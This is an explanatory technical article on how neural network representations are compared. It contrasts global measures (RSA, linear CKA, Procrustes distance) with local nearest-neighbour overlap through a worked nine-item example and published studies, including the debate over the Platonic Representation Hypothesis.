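# Local and global geometry in comparing neural network representations

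## How representations are compared, and what local and global mean

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron in the layer. This list is a vector, or a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. A thousand photographs give a thousand points, and photographs that the network represents similarly are close together. The arrangement of the points therefore shows which differences among the inputs the layer preserves.

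Researchers compare these arrangements for several reasons. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks with the same design but different random starting weights learn similar representations. Neuroscientists use related tools to ask whether a network arranges images the way a brain region does. Since 2024, much of the interest has come from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Minyoung Huh and colleagues' proposal that networks converge toward one shared representation of reality as they grow more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Whether the evidence supports that proposal depends heavily on the measure used. Scores based on nearest neighbours and scores based on all pairwise distances often lead to different conclusions about the same two networks.

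### From vectors to distances and neighbours

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) describe the usual set-up in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Two networks process the same fixed set of n inputs. For a chosen layer, each network yields a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. The n row vectors are the representation. Row i belongs to the same input in both matrices, so the two representations are paired sets of points. The number of columns can differ, say 768 in one network and 4,096 in the other, in which case one matrix cannot simply be subtracted from the other. Because the two representations share the same inputs, most measures compare relations among those inputs.

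Comparisons often use three relations between points, all computed from the same vectors. The distance matrix is an n by n table whose entry (i, j) is the distance between points i and j. Neuroscientists call it the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. The similarity matrix, or Gram matrix, holds inner products, each computed by multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The third relation is each point's list of nearest neighbours, found by sorting its row of the distance matrix and keeping the k closest points.

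The Gram matrix K already contains the distances, through an identity that Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use to put the common measures on one footing:

d(i, j)² = K(i, i) + K(j, j) − 2K(i, j)

The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their inner products with themselves minus twice their inner product with each other. For points at 1 and 3 on a line, this gives 1 + 9 − 6 = 4, so the distance is 2. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses this identity to prove that representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the entries of two distance matrices, depends on the vectors only through their Gram matrices, which contain their inner products. Distances also determine the Gram matrix, except for the position of the origin. Subtracting each row's mean from the table of squared distances, then each column's mean from the result, and multiplying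 by −½ gives the Gram matrix of the same points after their average is moved to the origin.

That missing origin can matter because the most similar point is not always the nearest. For the point at 1, the largest inner product is with the point at 3, but the nearest point is the one at 0. Shi and colleagues avoid this conflict by first scaling every vector to length one. The identity then reduces to d² = 2 − 2K, so a higher similarity always means a smaller distance.

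Computing the distances between points discards some of the information in their vectors. Shi and colleagues describe a chain of further steps: the distances determine the order of all distances from shortest to longest, that order determines how each point ranks the others, and those rankings determine each point's k nearest neighbours. In general, each of these steps also loses information, so it can't be reversed.

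### Why rotation and overall scale should not count

The individual coordinates of a representation are partly arbitrary. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the simplest case. Suppose a first layer computes W₁x and a second layer multiplies the result by W₂. If a matrix O rotates the first layer's output and the second layer undoes the rotation, the network computes W₂O⁻¹OW₁x. This is the same function as before, but every neuron between the two layers may have different values.

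The same trick works in large language models. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that one can rotate the vectors passing between the blocks of a transformer without changing the output, by adjusting the weights on either side. The proof relies on RMSNorm, a step between blocks that divides each vector by its length, which rotation does not alter. Many transformers instead use LayerNorm, which also subtracts a mean, so one must first fold the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. The learned gains that stretch individual coordinates need the same treatment because, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out, stretching and rotating do not generally commute.

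A score that rated the rotated copy as different would therefore be measuring a difference that doesn't affect the computation. Distances and inner products avoid this problem because rotations and reflections preserve both. Doubling the length of every vector entering RMSNorm also leaves its output unchanged, but it doubles all the distances. A sensible measure therefore has to use ranks or ratios, or divide out the overall scale.

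Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued for going further and ignoring every invertible linear map, including maps that stretch some directions and squeeze others, because the next layer could undo those as well. Kornblith and colleagues objected with a proof. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, the n points are typically linearly independent, and some linear map carries them onto any other n linearly independent points. A measure that ignores all such maps must therefore give every representation of that kind the same score. They added that training is sensitive to stretching, and that networks trained from different starting weights tend to develop similar dominant directions, a similarity that a measure would miss if it ignored stretching. They concluded that a measure should ignore only rotation and uniform scaling, and this has become the usual position.

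Ignoring rotation is not always appropriate. Klabunde and colleagues mention word vectors whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", and rotation destroys those meanings. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, found that what individual neurons respond to is not arbitrary, even in deep layers, which suggests that a comparison that ignores rotation misses some real agreement. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) lists RSA among the measures designed to ignore rotation, which is correct when RSA uses Euclidean distances. But many RSA studies define distance as one minus the correlation between two vectors. This distance can change under rotation, because correlation subtracts each vector's average over neurons, and that average depends on the choice of axes.

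### Near and far pairs, order and distance

Papers usually describe the choice of measure as one between local and global, but they disagree on what those words mean. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) calls nearest-neighbour overlap local and centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares two whole Gram matrices after centring, global. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) also calls CKA global, but describes the pairwise comparison in RSA as local, although both RSA and CKA use every pair of inputs. Much of the confusion comes from treating two distinctions as one.

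Similarity measures differ in which pairs of points affect the score. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs. A list of each point's ten nearest neighbours includes at most 10,000 of them, about 2%, all of which are near pairs. RSA and CKA use all the pairs, near and far.

The other distinction is whether a measure retains distance information, which is how far apart two points are, or only order information, which is whether they are closer together than another two. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) defines order information through two kinds of comparison. A triplet records whether point i is closer to j than to k, and a quadruplet records whether i and j are closer to each other than k and l are. Two representations can agree on every triplet but differ on a quadruplet. For example, suppose four points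 lie at 0, 1, 10 and 12 in one representation and at 0, 2, 10 and 11 in another. From each point, the other three are in the same order of distance in both representations, but the closest pair changes from the first two points to the last two.

Replacing every distance in a representation with its square root keeps all the distances in the same order, and so keeps every neighbour list, but changes the ratios between distances. A distance of 1 stays 1, while a distance of 40 shrinks to about 6.3. A set of points with the new distances always exists, though it may need more dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that order-preserving distortions can lower CKA while neighbour overlap stays perfect.

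However, order information is not necessarily weak. Soares and colleagues cite a result that, under suitable conditions, the full set of order comparisons determines a representation up to rotation and scale as the number of points grows without limit. A short neighbour list is so sparse because it keeps only a small part of that order.

These distinctions are central to a recent dispute. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhood relations ("who is near whom"), and that the apparent convergence in global measures largely disappears after a correction for chance. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that moving from neighbour overlap to CKA replaces near pairs with all pairs and also replaces order with distance, so either change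 could explain a difference in scores. The criticism is fair for those two measures, but Gröger and colleagues had already separated order from distance among near neighbours, and reported that only the neighbour relations agreed.

You and colleagues filled the gap with a measure built on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. The measure counts the links two trees have in common and ignores their lengths, so it gives order information about a structure that spans the whole set. "Global" has another meaning here, because it describes the tree as a whole, and You and colleagues note that individual links need not be long. The tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour. On the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, such links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared, so in practice this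 global score mostly repeats a local one.

The following table classifies the main measures by both distinctions. It includes representation topology divergence (RTD), a score based on how clusters and loops form as longer and longer links connect the points.

| Measure | Pairs that affect the score | What it retains |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood overlap | Each point and its k nearest neighbours | Order: who is among the nearest k |
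| RSA with rank correlation | All pairs | Order of all distances |
| RSA with ordinary correlation | All pairs | Distances, up to a shift and a rescaling |
| Linear CKA | All pairs | Distances, up to a rescaling |
| Spanning-tree overlap | Links that join all points, many of them short | Order: which links the tree uses |
| RTD | Links that merge clusters or create and fill loops, at every length | Distances |

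RSA appears in two rows because authors use the name for both versions. You et al. group it with CKA as a measure of numerical relations, which fits the version that uses ordinary correlation. The common version, which uses rank correlation, already uses order information from all pairs.

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), working in neuroscience, draw much the same distinction in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*. They transform the distance matrix with two adjustable thresholds, which let them vary the comparison from local to global and from full distances to a record only of which points are neighbours. They also give a reason to care more about near pairs. Once a brain area or a network can tell two stimuli apart perfectly, moving them further apart gains nothing, so differences among large distances may be idiosyncratic. Kornblith and colleagues' results support the opposite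 emphasis, because the Euclidean distances they found to be consistent across networks depend mainly on the few directions in which the points spread most. Which argument applies probably depends on whether one is studying fine distinctions or broad categories.

Wu and Khosla (2026) point out in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* that overlap scores and RSA scores are not on a common scale. An overlap of 0.3 and an RSA of 0.5 therefore do not show that two networks agree better globally than locally.

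### Nine items on a line

The following example varies the near pairs and the far pairs separately. Nine items lie on a line in three clusters, each with members a, b and c. In representation A, the clusters start at 0, 10 and 40. Within each cluster, a is at the start, b is one unit after a, and c is three units after a. Representation B keeps the clusters where they are and swaps b with c in each one. Representation C keeps the arrangement within each cluster and swaps the positions of clusters 2 and 3.

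| Item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| c1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| a2 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| b2 | 11 | 13 | 41 |
| c2 | 13 | 11 | 43 |
| a3 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| b3 | 41 | 43 | 11 |
| c3 | 43 | 41 | 13 |

Every item has a different nearest neighbour in B than in A. The nearest neighbour of a changes from b to c, that of b from a to c, and that of c from b to a. Yet no distance in the table changes by more than 4. From A to C, all nearest neighbours stay the same, but 18 of the 36 distances change by exactly 30, because cluster 1 is close to cluster 2 and far from cluster 3 in A, and close to cluster 3 and far from cluster 2 in C.

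Both changes move six of the nine items. All three representations occupy the same nine positions, so they contain the same 36 distances, assigned to different pairs of items. A, B and C would therefore be identical in a comparison that ignored the item labels, and any difference in score must come from which distances are assigned to which pairs.

Wu and Khosla built a larger toy example with the same design, using 20 points in five classes. In one version they rearranged the class centres and preserved the geometry inside each class, and in the other they kept the centres and shuffled the items within each class. Real representations are messier than either example, with hundreds or thousands of dimensions and overlapping clusters. The nine items are still enough to test a measure by hand. Its scores for A against B and for A against C show which change lowers it more.

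## Why distance matrices and kernel alignment follow the broad layout

In the nine-item example, no item has the same nearest neighbour in B as in A, but every item does in C. Yet by both linear CKA and RSA with ordinary correlation, B is almost identical to A and C is almost unrelated to it. Procrustes distance, which measures the gaps that remain after rotating one representation onto the other, gives the same result. All three measures add up squares or products of distances or coordinates, so the largest values dominate the sums.

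### RSA follows the spread of the distances

RSA involves two choices, as Klabunde and colleagues set out: how to measure the distance between two inputs within a representation, and how to compare the two resulting tables. Take Euclidean distance for the first choice and ordinary (Pearson) correlation for the second. Let d be the distance between two inputs in one representation, e the distance between the same inputs in the other, and d̄ and ē the averages over all pairs. Then

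RSA = Σ(d − d̄)(e − ē) / √[Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(e − ē)²]

where each sum includes every pair of inputs once. A pair's influence depends on how far its distances are from the average. Very near pairs therefore count as well as very far ones. But if one near pair is slightly closer than another, both are below average by almost the same amount, and swapping them barely changes the sum.

The 36 distances in A fall into four groups of nine. Their total squared deviation from the overall average of 20.5 comes partly from differences between the group averages and partly from variation within each group.

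| Pairs | Average distance | Squared deviation from group average differing from 20.5 | Squared deviation inside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a cluster | 2 | 3,080.25 | 6 |
| Clusters 1 and 2 | 10 | 992.25 | 28 |
| Clusters 2 and 3 | 30 | 812.25 | 28 |
| Clusters 1 and 3 | 40 | 3,422.25 | 28 |
| All 36 pairs | 20.5 | 8,307 | 90 |

The squared deviations of the distances from their overall average sum to 8,397. The nine within-cluster distances contribute 37% of this total, almost entirely because they are on average 18.5 units below the overall average. The variation among them, which determines each point's nearest neighbor, contributes only 6, or 0.07%. RSA therefore depends on which points are close together, but hardly at all on which neighbor is closest.

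Because A, B and C contain the same 36 distances, the correlation simplifies to 1 − (sum of squared changes) / (2 × 8,397). From A to B, the squared changes add up to 168, which gives a correlation of 0.99. From A to C, they add up to 16,312, which gives 0.03. Almost all of the 16,312 comes from the 18 distances that change by 30.

The imbalance grows with the separation between clusters. Placing the clusters ten times further apart would raise the 8,307 about a hundredfold and leave the 6 unchanged.

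### Linear CKA squares the variances

Linear CKA and RSA are close relatives. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes both as ways of comparing two tables of relations among the same inputs. For CKA, the tables are the Gram matrices K and L, computed after moving each representation's average to the origin:

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √[Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²]

Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between two centred Gram matrices, each treated as one long vector. Each centred Gram matrix is −½ times a table of squared distances with its row and column means removed. The −½ factors cancel in the cosine, so linear CKA is also the cosine similarity between the two centred tables of squared distances. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) likewise treats a centred version of RSA as equivalent to CKA.

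Squaring widens the gap between small and large distances. A distance of 40 is 20 times a distance of 2, but the square of 40 is 400 times the square of 2. Centring then makes each entry depend on where two points lie relative to the average position of all the points. In A, that average is 18, so a3, b3 and c3 have centred coordinates of 22, 23 and 25, and their pairwise products are 506, 550 and 575. Swapping b3 and c3, as in B, exchanges the 506 and the 550. Moving the whole cluster, as in C, reduces the product for a3 and b3 from 506 to 56. So nearby points can have large entries, but those entries mostly reflect where their cluster lies.

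For points on a line, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two lists of coordinates. The coordinates in A have a total squared deviation of 2,614, of which 2,600 comes from the positions of the clusters and 14 from the positions of items inside them. The correlation is 0.995 between A and B and −0.033 between A and C, so CKA is 0.99 for A and B and 0.001 for A and C.

Real representations spread in many directions, and Kornblith and colleagues rewrote CKA to show how much each one counts. The principal components of a representation are perpendicular directions, ordered by how widely the points spread along them. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i of the first representation, and uᵢ the list of the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length one. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same quantities for the second representation. Then

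CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √[Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ μⱼ²]

The term (uᵢ · vⱼ)² equals 1 when two components arrange the inputs identically, apart from a possible reflection, and 0 when their arrangements are uncorrelated. If both representations share a component with variance λ in each, it adds λ² to the numerator, so a shared component with ten times the variance adds a hundred times as much.

Suppose two representations share one component with variance 10, and each also has ten components with variance 1 that are uncorrelated with everything in the other. Half the variance in each representation then has no counterpart in the other, but CKA is still 100/110, or 0.91.

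A feature can have high variance without being important to the network. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that scaling or duplicating neurons changes how heavily CKA weights them. Suppose one network has ten copies of one neuron and a single copy of another, and a second network has the reverse. If the two neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, CKA is 20/101, or 0.20, even though both networks contain the same two features.

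### Procrustes distance is a least-squares residual

Procrustes distance compares the points themselves. One rotates or reflects the first representation to bring it as close as possible to the second, then adds up the squared gaps between paired points. For centred matrices X and Y,

distance² = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X, and ‖XᵀY‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The singular values are the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main directions. The result is a least-squares residual, so for a given alignment, one point 10 units out of place adds as much as 100 points each 1 unit out of place.

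The raw distance depends on the scale of the representations. Dividing each matrix by the square root of its sum of squares removes that dependence and gives a distance between 0 and 1.41. From A to B, six items move by 2, so the squared gaps add up to 24, and the scaled distance is 0.10. From A to C, six items move by 30, so the squared gaps add up to 5,400. Reflecting the line reduces that sum only to 5,056, and the scaled distance is 1.39, close to the maximum.

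Procrustes distance also gives more weight to large components, but less strongly than CKA. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows this with normalised Bures similarity, a score from 0 to 1 that carries the same information as the scaled Procrustes distance. The paper compares a dataset of neural activity with a copy in which one principal component has been perturbed. It proves that the effect on CKA grows with the square of that component's variance, while the effect on the Bures score grows linearly with the variance. Measurements on five neural datasets matched both predictions. For the two representations that share only half their variance, the Bures score is 0.5, compared with 0.91 for CKA.

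### Why rank correlation is still global

Many RSA studies use rank (Spearman) correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank from shortest to longest. Extremely long distances then get no extra weight for their size. In A, this raises the share of the variation that comes from the order of within-cluster distances from 0.07% to 1.4%. That share is still small, and B still scores higher than C.

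| Measure | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with ordinary correlation | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| RSA with rank correlation | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Scaled Procrustes distance (0 means identical) | 0.10 | 1.39 |

The remaining bias comes from the number of far pairs. With 1,024 inputs, only 1–2% of pairs link a point to one of its ten nearest neighbours, and rank correlation gives these pairs no extra weight.

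The order of the shortest distances affects rank correlation even less than their small number suggests, because distances that swap places within this group can't move far in the full ranking. Suppose that the pairs linking points to their ten nearest neighbours are the shortest 1% of all pairs, and that the pairs linking them to their next ten are the next 1%. Reversing the order of this shortest 2% replaces every point's ten nearest neighbours, so neighbourhood overlap falls from 1 to 0, but rank correlation only falls from 1 to 0.99998. In general, reversing the shortest fraction f of the distances lowers rank correlation by about 2f³.

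*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* used RSA to map how strongly the responses of different brain regions to scenes agreed across people and with vision and language models. Switching from ordinary to rank correlation barely changed the map, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.99 across regions. Replacing RSA with CKA changed more, though the correlation with the original map was still 0.91. CKA raised the scores of a region involved in recognising objects and lowered those of early visual areas, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

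### Agreement in the three largest components

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the agreement between vision and language models depends on the largest components. They gave the vision model DINOv2 5,000 images spread evenly over ImageNet's categories, and gave the language model OpenLLaMA 500-word descriptions of the same images. They then rebuilt each representation from its largest component alone, from its two largest, and so on, and compared the two models at each step.

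Rank-based RSA peaked at 0.75 with three components and fell to 0.55 with all components included. Linear CKA also peaked at three, but fell by only 0.01. These three components held 27% of the variance in one representation and 31% in the other, yet they carried 80% of the weight in CKA. The formula's squared weighting explains why the remaining components had so little effect on the score, even though they held most of the variance.

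The remaining, smaller components probably contain structure that models of the same kind share. Koepke and colleagues argue that these components are not simply noise by comparing each shortened representation with its own full version. The correlation was only about 0.7 with three components and rose as they added more. This is weak evidence, because a shortened representation must approach the full one even if the added components are pure noise. Their comparisons within a modality are more convincing. Agreement fell from its peak by only 0.02 between two vision models and by 0.003 between two language models, whereas independent noise would have reduced it there too.

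Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern beyond OpenLLaMA. They tested twelve language models on both individual images and category averages, and RSA peaked at three components in 23 of 24 cases. It then fell by 0.10 to 0.25 for individual images and by 0.05 to 0.08 for category averages.

This experiment also shows that rank-based RSA can be sensitive to small components, because when many distances are nearly equal, a small component can decide their order. This is different from being sensitive to near neighbours. With five images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, only 0.08% of the pairs come from the same category, so nearly all of the fall in RSA must come from the order of distances between images in different categories. For example, differences among individual dogs can change which dog is closest to a particular boat.

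The choice between CKA and RSA affects how large the gap between vision and language appears. Koepke and colleagues used the agreement between vision models as a ceiling. Agreement between vision and language reached 83–92% of that ceiling when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. This difference comes largely from how strongly each score favours the biggest components. It doesn't come from a contrast between local and global measurement, because both scores use all pairs.

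### Outliers and dominant images

Researchers first noticed the effects of this weighting in image classifiers. Heatmaps of CKA between all pairs of layers in very deep or wide networks contained large blocks, in which many consecutive layers appeared almost identical. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these blocks to a small group of images.

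Most images had small values along the first principal component, but some had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same design. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the most dominant 10% of images, the block disappeared in all three runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

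The eigenvalue formula explains the result. As the first component's share of the variance approaches one, CKA approaches (u₁ · v₁)², the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. The high scores correctly indicated that the layers shared the direction created by the dominant images, but they gave little information about how the layers arranged the other images.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that the same weighting can make CKA very low when most relations are intact. They considered a centred representation and a copy in which some of the points have all moved in the same direction. As the length of the move increases without limit, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

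[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × (‖m‖² / s) × √D

Here ρ is the fraction of points that stay in place, m is their average position, and s is the average squared length of all the vectors in the original. D is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which is large when the variance is spread evenly over many directions. The product of the first two factors is the share of the original variance that separates the moved points from the rest. If the two groups were not already far apart, that share is small, and so is the limit. For example, moving cluster 2 of representation A further and further away lowers CKA with the original towards 0.08, without changing any nearest neighbour.

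Davari and colleagues tested the effect on 20,000 artificial points from two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions. They moved one cube away from the other, which preserved every distance within each cube. CKA quickly fell below 0.2, consistent with the formula's limit of about 0.11. CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which gives more weight to nearby pairs of points, did not fall.

The next experiment used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Moving the representations of one category in a direction that kept them on the correct side of every boundary between categories brought the CKA between the original and altered versions close to zero. The same linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image could also produce a low CKA score, but only if it moved extremely far.

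In another experiment, Davari and colleagues trained the network to preserve its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. They made the CKA heatmap resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin and other pictures, while accuracy stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of the original 85.9%. When they instead raised the CKA between all layers, the network shifted its representations of some images from one category far from those of the other images, much as in the theorem, although the training did not explicitly target this shift.

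These results prove that CKA can change greatly when a network's behaviour does not. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary training, and Davari and colleagues acknowledged that some of the shifts may not arise in many applications. They also cited earlier work by Frances Ding and colleagues that found the opposite error, in which removing low-variance components barely changed CKA even when doing so considerably reduced the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the representation.

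Some later studies limit outliers before computing a score. Koepke and colleagues, following the original work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, clip extreme activations at the 95th percentile and scale each vector to length one, so no single input can lie arbitrarily far from the others. The score still weights directions by λ², so a few directions can dominate it if many inputs spread along them.

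### When the broad layout is what matters

CKA's weighting towards large components can be useful. Removing the variances from the numerator of its formula and dividing by the number of components gives mean squared canonical correlation, which counts every component equally. Kornblith and colleagues compared the two scores on ten networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights. For each layer, they searched for the most similar layer in every other network. Linear CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the unweighted score. The large components evidently held the structure these networks shared. Near the output, the networks shared about ten directions, matching the number of categories in CIFAR-10.

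Broad comparisons can also depend less on the choice of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) repeatedly drew subsets of images and recalculated the similarity between models. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel varied slightly more even with 30,000. The paper attributes the difference to local scores depending more on the details of individual images. Stable scores can still be inaccurate, and Gröger and colleagues note that the usual CKA estimator can inflate scores in finite samples.

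Some questions are mainly about far pairs. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) asked in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* whether vision models organise objects as people do. For one of their datasets, participants saw images from three categories, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and picked the odd one out. This dataset contained 1.46 million judgements about images from 1,854 object categories. For two other datasets, people arranged images on a screen so that the distances reflected similarity, and the researchers compared these arrangements with the models using rank-based RSA.

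*Human alignment of neural network representations* reports that a model's size and architecture had almost no effect on its agreement with human similarity judgements, whereas its training data and objective mattered much more. A list of each image's nearest neighbours would have been a poor basis for this comparison. It could show that a cat is near a dog, but it would usually omit how far both are from a candelabra, or whether a candelabra is closer to a table than to a knife.

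## What neighbourhood overlap keeps and discards

Neighbourhood overlap gives the opposite result from the distance-based measures on the nine items. With one neighbour per item, A scores 0 against B and 1 against C. The results differ because the overlap score uses so little of each distance matrix.

### From vectors to an overlap score

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this measure, under the name mutual k-nearest neighbours, as their main evidence that networks converge. To compare two representations X and Y of the same n inputs, one does the following:

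1. Scale every vector to length one.
2. For each point, rank the other n − 1 points from nearest to farthest, once in X and once in Y.
3. Keep the first k points of each ranking.
4. Count the points that appear in both lists, and divide by k.
5. Average the result over all n points.

If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the two lists for point i, then

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The score runs from 0, when no point keeps any of its neighbours, to 1, when every point keeps all of them. Huh and colleagues set k to 10. They compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, and compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions.

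After step 1, the nearest points are also the most similar by cosine, so Koepke and colleagues could find them with fast Euclidean search. But cosine similarity depends on where the origin is. Adding the same vector to every point preserves all Euclidean distances but changes the angles between the points, which can change their neighbours. Klabunde and colleagues therefore list rotation and uniform scaling, but not translation, as changes that do not affect the cosine version. If one skips step 1 and uses Euclidean distance, translation no longer affects the score, but the length of each vector matters.

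The nine items lie on a line, where scaling to length one would put almost all of them in the same place, so the example uses plain distances. The nearest neighbours are the same in all three clusters:

| Item | Nearest in A | Nearest in B | Nearest in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | b |
| b | a | c | a |
| c | b | a | b |

No row has the same entry for A and B, so their overlap at k = 1 is 0. Every row has the same entry for A and C, so their overlap is 1.

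Huh and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing overlap over CKA. First, the exact similarity between a network's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Second, CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. The second reason weakens their evidence, because a trend is less convincing when researchers pick the measure that shows it. However, Huh and colleagues also tried other measures, most of which agreed closely with one another on the 78 vision models.

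### Jaccard overlap and cycle-kNN

Jaccard overlap replaces the k in the denominator with the number of distinct points in the two lists combined. If two lists of ten share three points, overlap is 3/10, or 0.30, and Jaccard overlap is 3/17, or 0.18. In general, a point with overlap s has Jaccard overlap s/(2 − s). The two scores agree at 0 and 1, and Jaccard is lower in between. Papers sometimes confuse them. For example, Huh and colleagues describe their measure in a table as intersection over union, which is Jaccard overlap, but their formula divides by k.

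For a single point, the two scores always rank comparisons in the same order, but their averages over many points may not. Suppose one pair of networks has an overlap of 0.5 at every point, and another has 0.9 at half the points and 0 at the rest. Average overlap is higher for the first pair, at 0.50 against 0.45, but average Jaccard overlap is higher for the second, at 0.41 against 0.33, because it gives more weight to agreement concentrated in some of the points.

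Cycle-kNN finds the k nearest neighbours of each point i in Y, then looks up the neighbours of each of those points in X. Point i counts as consistent if it appears in any of these k lists, and the score is the share of consistent points. Gröger and colleagues call this stricter than overlap, but appearing in one list is enough, however few neighbours point i has in common between X and Y.

The nine items show that cycle-kNN can be higher or lower than overlap. In the comparison of A with B at k = 1, starting in B, the nearest neighbour of b in B is c, and the nearest neighbour of c in A is b, so b is consistent. Items a and c do not return to themselves, so the score is 1/3, although overlap is 0. In the comparison of A with C, a and b return to themselves because they are each other's nearest neighbours, but c leads to b, which leads to a. The score is 2/3, although overlap is 1. Comparing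 A with itself also gives 2/3, because nearest neighbours are not always mutual. A cycle-kNN score below 1 therefore does not prove that two representations differ.

### Why the score is local

If neither of two points is on the other's neighbour list in X or Y, the distance between them can double or halve without affecting the score, as long as they stay off each other's lists. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, at least 96% of pairs are off each other's lists in both X and Y.

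Each point also has a weight of exactly 1/n in the score, whether it lies in a dense cluster or far from everything else, which limits the effect of outliers. With 1,000 points and k = 10, suppose one point moves very far away. Its own list may change completely, which lowers the score by at most 0.001. It also disappears from the lists that contained it, ten on average. The overlap for each of those lists falls by at most 0.1, which lowers the score by about another 0.001. CKA has no comparable limit, as Davari and colleagues showed by moving a single image. The drawback of equal weighting is that a category that supplies half the inputs determines half the score.

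Finally, overlap is unaffected by any distortion that preserves the order of each point's neighbours by distance, such as the square-root example given earlier. One cluster can even expand while another shrinks, provided that this order stays the same for every point. At a single k, the order can change too, as long as each point keeps the same k nearest neighbours.

### What the lists leave out

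Overlap ignores the order of the neighbours in each list. Huh and colleagues give the example of {a, b, c} and {c, a, b}, which count as identical. In the nine-item example, A and B rank each item's two nearest neighbours in opposite orders, so raising k from 1 to 2 raises their overlap from 0 to 1. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that if each cluster contains k points and lies far from the others, shuffling points inside a cluster leaves the overlap for k − 1 neighbours at exactly 1.

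Distances are also missing. You and colleagues put them back by giving each shared neighbour a weight instead of a full point:

weight = exp(−|log d − log e| / τ)

Here d and e are the neighbour's distances in the two representations, each divided by the 90th percentile of all distances in its own representation. The number τ sets the tolerance. When τ is very large, every shared neighbour has a weight close to 1 and the score becomes ordinary overlap. You et al. found that as τ fell, agreement between vision and language models weakened and rose less with model capability. Shared neighbours are thus often at different relative distances. But the test quickly becomes strict as τ falls. A neighbour whose distances differ by 5% has a weight of 0.95 at τ = 1 but only 0.008 at τ = 0.01, which You et al. treat as a moderate setting.

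The lists can also omit where clusters lie relative to one another. If every cluster is well separated and has more than k members, each point's list contains only members of its own cluster. Overlap then stays the same however the clusters are arranged, which is why C scores 1 against A.

Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, studied neighbours and clusters in ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers. The composition of neighbourhoods changed mostly in a few layers near the output. Doimo also located peaks in the density of the points to see how groups of categories separated. Animals split from objects at about layer 97, and peaks for the final categories emerged around layer 140. A short list of each point's neighbours would usually miss how these groups are arranged.

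### The cut at rank k

Neighbourhood overlap fully counts the neighbour at rank k and ignores the one at rank k + 1, even if their distances are almost equal. Suppose b1 in representation A were at 1.49 instead of 1, between a1 at 0 and c1 at 3. Its nearest neighbour would be a1, at a distance of 1.49, followed by c1 at 1.51. Moving b1 0.02 towards c1 would make c1 the nearest. No distance would have changed by more than 0.02, but overlap at k = 1 between the representations before and after the move would be 8/9.

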